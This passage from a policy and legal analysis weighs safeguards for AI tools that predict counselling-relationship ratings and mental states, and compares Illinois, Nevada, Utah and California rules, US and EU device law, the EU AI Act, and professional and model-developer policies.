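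Hudson, Phan and Randall (2026) found the same conditional support when they reviewed 35 studies for *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health Care*. Clinicians preferred AI as a supplement rather than a replacement, and worried about privacy, overreliance and unclear responsibility. However, only three of the studies covered tools that monitor or predict symptoms, and only four covered tools that give clinicians feedback on their own work. General enthusiasm for AI in these studies is therefore weak evidence that counsellors would accept software that scores their relationships with clients.

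Peer specialists support others by drawing on their own experience of mental illness or addiction. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (Peng, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with 16 peer specialists and 10 people who use their services. Participants discussed comic strips about a model that recommends resources and support. They saw possible benefits, but feared that generic advice would displace local knowledge, damage trust and gradually weaken peer workers' skills. They wanted people with lived experience to keep judging the model's output. The workshops involved one organisation in New Jersey, so they don't show how common these views are.

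### Whether recording changes what clients disclose

If clients say less because software is listening, the counsellor will learn less than they would have without the tool. Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist interviewed by NPR, thinks clients do hold back, because they feel that something else is in the room. Quinn's experience supports this less clearly. She froze when she noticed the recording, then carried on talking, and only later felt violated.

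This evidence consists of an opinion and a single case, so it cannot show how large the effect is or whether it fades as clients get used to recording. The effect may be greatest for clients with the most to lose, such as a parent in a custody dispute. Text counselling already produces a written record, so the tool changes only who or what reads it.

Researchers could test whether recording makes clients hold back by recruiting clients who would accept either arrangement and randomly assigning them to recorded or unrecorded sessions. Because the unrecorded sessions would have no transcripts to compare, an independent researcher could ask each client afterwards whether they had held anything back. The trial would leave out people who refuse to be recorded, and recording may affect them most.

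### Short retention and limited access

A service can keep data from reaching an employer, a court or a hacker by deleting it. It can delete recordings once it has transcripts, delete transcripts once the counsellor has checked the notes, and let only the treating counsellor and a supervisor open what remains. Berries, a company that sells an AI note-taker, told NPR that it deletes audio immediately but stores transcripts. That protects the client's voice, but the transcripts would still contain the words that mattered in Kamrass's case.

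Removing names from data is not an adequate substitute for deleting it. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy points out that the details needed to analyse a case are often the ones that identify the person. For example, former colleagues could recognise a nurse from a transcript that says she lost her job while nine months pregnant.

However, deleting transcripts has drawbacks. If the software's summary leaves out a client's remark about saving up tablets, a new counsellor who receives only the summary cannot find it. The service also needs some transcripts to test the tool and investigate complaints. One compromise is to keep each transcript until the counsellor has compared it with the summary and any handover is complete. Sessions used for testing could be stored separately with the clients' permission. Predictions also need a deletion date, because a suicide-risk score has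 almost no clinical value after a few weeks but could still harm the client if someone else obtained it.

These limits fail if the software company keeps its own copies. Record-keeping laws and court orders that arrive before the deletion date may also override them.

### Contracts that ban secondary use

A contract can stop a software company from selling session data, passing predictions to insurers or training products on them. It should cover predictions and anonymised data as well as transcripts, and still apply if another company buys the business. For example, in March 2026 Universal Health Services, a large American healthcare provider, announced that it would buy the online therapy company Talkspace for $835 million.

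Only full-time principal investigators can apply for the counselling data used in the alliance predictor research, and they need approval from an ethics board and a review by their institution. They must also sign a binding agreement not to share the data with anyone else. Large customers can also negotiate terms for data use. Talkspace agreed to change its data policy for New York City, which pays for the service, after parents' advocates accused the company of sharing teenagers' information with technology companies through website trackers. A city spokesperson told Proof News that the data may be used only to provide the service.

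Crisis Text Line's promise on its website had no such force, because the organisation could remove it whenever it liked. The same chief executive led both parties to the Loris licence, so neither had much reason to object. A ban is stronger when the client can enforce it and an independent party has to agree to any change. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, so it could not have stopped the court from ordering Talkspace to hand over Kamrass's messages.

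### Logs, audits and a rule for switching the tool off

Someone needs to check that the other safeguards are working. A log can record who opened each prediction, which model version produced it, whether anyone exported it and what the counsellor did next. An auditor could use the log to find, for example, that a manager had opened 300 bond predictions in the week before staff appraisals. Psypilot logs system events for this kind of check and, according to Roca and colleagues, does not train its models on patients' information.

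Auditors need to be independent and have access to the facts. In 2018 EPIC called Crisis Text Line a "model steward of personal data" after a discussion about its methods, but EPIC had not done a technical review or heard about Loris. Crisis Text Line had an ethics committee that included outside academics, but apparently did not consult it about the Loris arrangement. A good auditor would therefore ask to see every contract that involves the data, and check the logs rather than rely on a description of them.

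Managers could misuse the tool's logs to punish counsellors who ignore its warnings, so access to logs should be as restricted as access to predictions.

Before a service starts using the tool, it should decide what would make it stop. Suppose the service expects 80% sensitivity and checks the tool against each new set of 50 true cases. It could stop using the tool if the tool detects fewer than 35 of them. The table shows how often this rule would lead to a shutdown, assuming the cases are independent.

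| True sensitivity | Chance of switching the tool off after 50 cases |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
| 70% | 43% |
| 60% | 90% |

The rule rarely stops a tool that works as expected and usually catches a severe decline, but it misses a moderate one more than half the time. A stricter cut-off would catch more declines but also cause more unnecessary shutdowns. Some events should stop the tool immediately, without any counting, such as an unannounced change of model or the discovery that predictions have reached an insurer.

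The rule should name the practice that has to stop as well as the product. According to Becker's Behavioral Health in *UnitedHealth mental health policies put patient care at risk*, ProPublica alleges that United "quietly rebranded" ALERT after the settlements and continued to flag people who had a lot of therapy. Counsellors also need to be able to work without the tool. If a service has stopped handing out alliance questionnaires and its counsellors have lost the habit of asking clients how the sessions are going, it will have no information about the alliance when the software is switched off.

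## What laws and professional rules allow

A counselling service can follow every safeguard in its own contracts and settings and still break the law. Several American states now regulate what therapists may do with AI, and both the United States and the European Union treat some decision-support software as a medical device. Most of these rules distinguish between supporting a professional and doing the professional's work, as Li and colleagues do, but lawmakers draw the line in different places, and Illinois probably prohibits the use of the alliance predictor.

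### Illinois's 2025 act

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* covers counsellors, psychologists, social workers, marriage and family therapists and several other licensed professions. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 4 August 2025 and it took effect immediately, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). Professionals may use AI for two kinds of task:

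- Administrative support: scheduling, billing, insurance claims, and messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice.
- Supplementary support: other tasks that involve no therapeutic communication. Examples are preparing therapy notes, organising referrals, and analysing anonymised data to track clients' progress or identify trends, as long as a licensed professional reviews the analysis.

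The professional keeps full responsibility for everything the software produces and for how it uses data. The professional may not let AI do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication, which includes offering empathy and reassurance
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
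- detect emotions or mental states

The Act also bars anyone from offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it, so no one may sell a chatbot there as a therapist.

When AI provides supplementary support and the session is recorded or transcribed, the professional must tell the client in writing that AI will be involved and for what specific purpose. The client must then agree in writing, and can withdraw consent later. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, so a link to terms of service like the one Crisis Text Line sent to texters would not be enough.

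The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not specify whether each session, each client or the decision to use a tool counts as a violation. A service that ran a forbidden tool on 2,236 sessions, the number Li and colleagues analysed, could in theory owe more than $22 million if each session counted, but at most $10,000 if only the decision to use the tool did.

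### Whether Illinois allows a tool that only informs

The ban on detecting emotions or mental states is the main obstacle for prediction tools. The Act doesn't define "detect", "emotions" or "mental states", so a lawyer could argue that the ban covers the alliance predictor or that it doesn't.

Questions about the bond are, in effect, about whether the client feels liked and respected by the counsellor. Software that estimates the answers is therefore estimating feelings, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by detecting emotions. The case for calling it emotion detection is weaker for questions about goals and tasks, where the client judges whether the work is useful. A service could also argue that "mental states" means clinical conditions, and that a series of alliance ratings only tracks a client's progress, which the Act allows.

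But the permission to track progress covers only anonymised data, and a counsellor has to know which client a rating belongs to. The service could remove names before the software reads a transcript and restore them afterwards, but data it can so easily link to a client probably don't count as anonymised. The list of permitted tasks is not exhaustive, so the tool might still count as supplementary support on some other ground, but it would also have to fall outside the ban.

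The service could not defend itself just by saying that a counsellor reviews every rating. The Act allows AI to draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it, but it has no such exception for detecting mental states. Because lawmakers included the exception in one item of the list and not in the next, a court would probably conclude that they left it out deliberately. Read this way, the Act allows software to propose a treatment but not to estimate how the client feels, which is almost the opposite of what Li and colleagues recommend.

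A suicide-risk score has the same problem, because suicidal thoughts are a mental state on any ordinary reading. A tool that highlights the client's remark about saving up tablets and leaves the counsellor to interpret it is more likely to be legal. So is software that writes "the client said she felt anxious" in a session summary, since it reports her words rather than inferring her mood.

Whether the ban applies also depends on the user's profession. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its limits on AI do not appear to apply to a psychiatrist who uses the same tool.

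### Other states

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A state that bans these chatbots may or may not also regulate software that professionals use themselves.

Nevada's 2025 law, Assembly Bill 406, stops companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental-health care. It also limits therapists to using AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and managing session notes, whose accuracy they must check. It has no broader category of supplementary support, so an alliance predictor would be even harder to fit under it than under Illinois's law. Tennessee's 2026 law is narrower. It mainly bars companies from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, a ban that does not affect a counsellor reading a predicted rating.

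Utah, which is not on the list, is more permissive towards professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) treats assessing the risk of harm, assisting with diagnosis and monitoring therapists' performance as legitimate uses with benefits and risks. Therapists must obtain informed consent, monitor the tool's accuracy, and keep using their own judgement when software suggests a diagnosis. The document gives the example of software that has processed many cases of postnatal depression in women aged 20 to 40 and suggests that diagnosis for a childless woman of 28. A therapist who knows the client could spot the error immediately.

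A counsellor in Illinois could therefore face a penalty for using a predicted depression score that a counsellor in Utah could use with official advice.

### California's SB 903 and its veto

California's legislature used Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903 to try to combine the Illinois model with a larger role for professional review. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the bill's sponsors as the state's associations of psychologists, marriage and family therapists, and behavioural health providers. The board supported the July version on condition that lawmakers amended it. The final version passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

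Earlier versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), like the Illinois act, barred professionals from letting AI detect mental states at all. The final version barred this only "without review and approval by a licensed professional", and applied the same condition to diagnoses, treatment plans, triage and screening. Under that version, a counsellor could have used the alliance predictor as Li and colleagues intend.

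The next table applies both texts to the five outputs used earlier to test the difference between informing and treating. Its entries are interpretations of the wording, not court rulings, and assume that clients have consented.

| Output | Illinois act | SB 903 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted bond rating | Probably forbidden | Allowed with professional approval |
| Predicted depression score | Probably forbidden | Allowed with professional approval |
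| Risk flag that reorders a waiting list | Probably forbidden | Forbidden unless a professional approves the order |
| Suggested reply sent with one click | Unclear | Probably allowed with professional approval |
| Session summary | Allowed | Allowed |

It is unclear whether Illinois law allows software to suggest replies for a counsellor to send. The software never contacts the client directly, but the law does not allow supplementary support to involve therapeutic communication, and drafting a sentence to comfort someone in distress seems to be therapeutic communication.

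SB 903 would have regulated questionnaires more leniently than predictions of clients' answers. Software could have given a client a standard questionnaire, added up the score and sent it to a professional without anyone's prior approval, provided it drew no conclusion from the score. A depression score predicted from a transcript would not have qualified, because the client had not answered a questionnaire.

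The bill was also fairer to employees than the Illinois act. An employer who required a tool would have been responsible for deploying it lawfully, and boards could not have disciplined a counsellor for a violation caused solely by a feature outside the counsellor's control. Clients could have refused recording without losing any right to care. But the bill's rule on data mostly repeated existing law, since it barred companies from selling session data or training models on them only "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law".

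*California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Azra Bihorac, Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including a requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions. He invited lawmakers to find a narrower way to protect professional judgement.

The objection has some force. If software screens 10,000 people and a professional spends two minutes approving each result, the approvals take about 333 hours. A service could save most of that time by having the professional approve only positive results, but then nobody would check for people the software had missed. A narrower bill could have required approval for decisions that delay or deny care and allowed regular checks of a random sample for the rest.

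Newsom did sign two related bills. AB 1979 requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when decision-support software informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing work reserved for licence holders. SB 503 requires developers and users of such software to identify and reduce specified risks of bias. Neither bill contains SB 903's detailed list of what AI may do in psychotherapy.

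### When the software is a medical device

State laws on therapy regulate how professionals work. Device laws regulate the product, and depend heavily on what its maker intends it for.

US law defines a medical device as a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. A tool that only estimates how a client would rate the counselling relationship may therefore fall outside device law. The argument that it does would be much weaker if the maker advertised the same estimate as a sign that treatment for depression was failing.

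The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software even when it does concern a disease. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
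- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options did not qualify. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency advises makers to describe the data and logic behind the software, how well it performed in testing, and what patient information is missing, so that independent review is possible.

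A language model that predicts a depression score from a chat log could satisfy the first three conditions. The condition on independent review is harder to meet, because nobody can follow the calculation through 8 billion parameters and the written explanation may have had no part in producing the score. A counsellor can reread the client's words and form an independent view of the client, but that is different from reviewing the basis for the software's score. Software that highlights a remark meets this condition much more easily than software that gives a score. A tool that analyses the client's tone of voice could also fail the condition on signals, even if it produces the same score.

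The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no such exclusion for advice that a professional can check. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information used for decisions about diagnosis or therapy is at least class IIa, the second-lowest class. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. From class IIa upwards, the maker's own declaration that the product complies is not enough, and an independent certifying organisation must approve it.

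European guidance links these classes to the regulators' scheme of informing, driving, and treating or diagnosing. Software that only informs is in class IIa however serious the condition, while software that drives care in a critical situation is in class IIb. A suicide-risk flag used to decide whom a counsellor sees first would probably be in class IIb. Describing it as only informative might lower it to class IIa, but it would still need outside approval.

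The rule still applies only to software with a medical purpose. Software may have no such purpose if a university service uses its alliance ratings to train counsellors, especially if many of the service's clients have no disorder. The rule is much more likely to apply if a service uses the same ratings to decide whether a patient with depression needs a different therapy.

### Emotion recognition in the EU AI Act

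The EU's AI Act also regulates emotion recognition, but those rules largely exclude tools that read only text. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or voice.

The European Commission explained in its February 2025 guidelines that inferring emotions from the content of written text does not count as emotion recognition, but inferring them from the way someone types does. The alliance predictor reads a chat log, so it is not an emotion recognition system by this definition. It could become one if its developers added typing speed or pauses between keystrokes as inputs. Hallmen and colleagues' tool fits the definition far better because it uses patients' faces and voices as well as their words.

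Illinois and the EU use similar wording, but the Illinois ban depends on what the software infers, while the EU definition depends on what data it uses. A text tool that estimates sadness is therefore probably both illegal for an Illinois counsellor to use and outside the EU definition.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned the use of biometric data to recognise emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A university counselling service that analysed students' voices for emotion would have to show that its purpose was medical, and the Commission interprets that exception narrowly. A manager who used voice analysis to monitor counsellors' own emotions at work would be even less likely to qualify. In other settings, the Act classes emotion recognition as "high-risk" and imposes duties on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

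Text tools can be high-risk for other reasons. The category includes AI that monitors or evaluates people's performance at work, so a service that ranked its counsellors by predicted alliance ratings could be covered even without analysing voices or faces. It also includes AI that triages patients in emergency healthcare and AI in medical devices that need outside approval.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, such as evaluating workers, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education already applies.

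### What professional bodies require

Professional codes contain little about AI specifically, but they already make counsellors responsible for the tools they use. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code of ethics makes counsellors responsible for applying, scoring and interpreting assessments properly, whether they do the work themselves or use technology. It also requires them to consider an instrument's validity, reliability and limitations before choosing it. A counsellor who put a predicted depression score in a client's record without knowing how well the tool had been tested could breach that duty.

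The American Psychological Association's 2017 ethics code contains a similar rule for automated scoring. In 2025, the association added guidance on AI, advising psychologists to tell clients about it, check its output for errors and bias, protect clients' data and make the final decisions themselves. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's work group goes further and recommends evaluating a tool before using it in daily practice.

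The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board has posted the letter from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy on its website. The letter gives Kansas counsellors useful advice, but posting it does not make it a Kansas rule.

| Text | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| American Counseling Association code, 2014 | Members, and licence holders in states that have adopted it |
| American Psychological Association code, 2017 | Members, and licence holders in states that have adopted it |
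| American Psychological Association guidance on AI, 2025 | Nobody directly |
| Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy report, 2026 | Nobody directly |
| Utah guidance letter, 2025 | Nobody directly, though it describes duties that Utah therapists have under other rules |

If something goes wrong, a client's lawyer could use even non-binding advice as evidence of what a careful professional would have done.

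The Utah letter divides AI into predictive systems, which produce a label or a value, and generative systems, which produce flexible text. The alliance predictor produces both a rating and a text explanation, so a counsellor has to check each separately.

### What model developers allow

A service that builds its own tool must also follow the terms set by the underlying model's developer. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its models to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A counsellor who reviews a prediction before acting on it would normally satisfy this condition. The policies also forbid inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational settings, except where necessary for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the EU ban, this rule is not limited to biometric data, so a university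 service that infers emotions from text could break OpenAI's terms without breaching the EU ban.

Anthropic's September 2025 policy treats therapy and mental health as a high-risk use. A qualified professional must review the output before it reaches a consumer, and the consumer must know that AI was involved. These requirements cover consumer products, not business tools, so they matter more for a chatbot than for a rating that only a counsellor sees.

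The alliance predictor is based on Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta forbids users to practise a health profession without a licence or to infer health information about people without the legal right to do so. It is unlikely to notice a breach, because a service can run the model entirely on its own computers. OpenAI can at least close a customer's account if it detects misuse. Both companies' terms are contracts with their customers, and give counselling clients little or no means of enforcing them.

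### The case that the laws are too broad

The Illinois Act may forbid useful tools along with dangerous ones. It makes no exception for predicting the bond between client and counsellor, even though a wrongly low rating usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary question. It does allow AI to write a treatment plan if a professional approves it. The risk of harm to the client cannot explain why the Act is stricter about the prediction than about the plan.

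A ban also makes it hard to find out whether a tool works. Nobody has published a trial of whether language-model predictions help clients, and the Illinois act has no exemption for research. A later Illinois bill proposed a limited exemption, on the grounds that research with proper safeguards can advance knowledge without weakening consumer protection. SB 903 would have exempted research by academic and non-profit institutions from the start.

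Critics can also question the motives behind these laws. According to the National Law Review, the Illinois act is meant to protect the jobs of the state's qualified behavioural health providers as well as patients. Professional associations sponsored SB 903, and their members would lose work if software replaced them. Their safety concerns may still be right, but this interest is a reason to want evidence for each restriction, particularly where help is scarce. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers.

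Supporters of a broad ban can argue that narrow rules are easy to evade. If Illinois allowed software to estimate feelings but not disorders, a company could relabel a depression score as a "low mood index". Clients also have an interest in not having their feelings read by a machine, even an accurate one. That interest could justify requiring their consent, as the Act already does for recorded sessions, but it is a weaker reason to ban the tool for clients who want their counsellor to use it.

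### The case that the laws are too weak

The laws set few requirements for accuracy. Illinois does not require anyone to test the note-taking tools it permits, even though a tool's summary could leave out a disclosure of suicidal plans. SB 903 would have let a professional approve a diagnosis from software whose output no one had compared with real diagnoses. Medical-device laws do more to ensure that makers test their products, but may not apply to a tool whose maker describes it as non-medical.

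Lawmakers also rely heavily on professional approval. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* analysis (2026) starts from the danger of relying on "AI therapists" without clinical oversight. In experiments, however, professionals often accepted wrong advice they were free to reject. Oversight is still better than none, but a law that requires only a signature can produce a record of approvals with little checking.

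Counsellors who do check may need protection from their employers. California's AB 2575 would have protected clinicians who overrode decision-support software. It would also have limited a legal defence that shifts responsibility to clinicians who fail to override the software. Governor Newsom vetoed this bill as well. Nonalgorithmic reports that he objected that the bill would have made the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise, and that he did not address the part about liability. Lawmakers could meet the objection by giving such disputes to a licensing board. Until they do, counsellors in California have a general right to independent judgement under AB 1979, but not AB 2575's specific protection for overriding a tool their employer has bought.

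The largest gap in the law is outside counselling. The Illinois act's limits on AI apply to licensed professionals, and it exempts peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A client can therefore describe a session to a general-purpose chatbot and ask whether their counsellor likes them. The chatbot may answer with great confidence, although the counsellor could face a penalty for consulting a tested tool on the same question.
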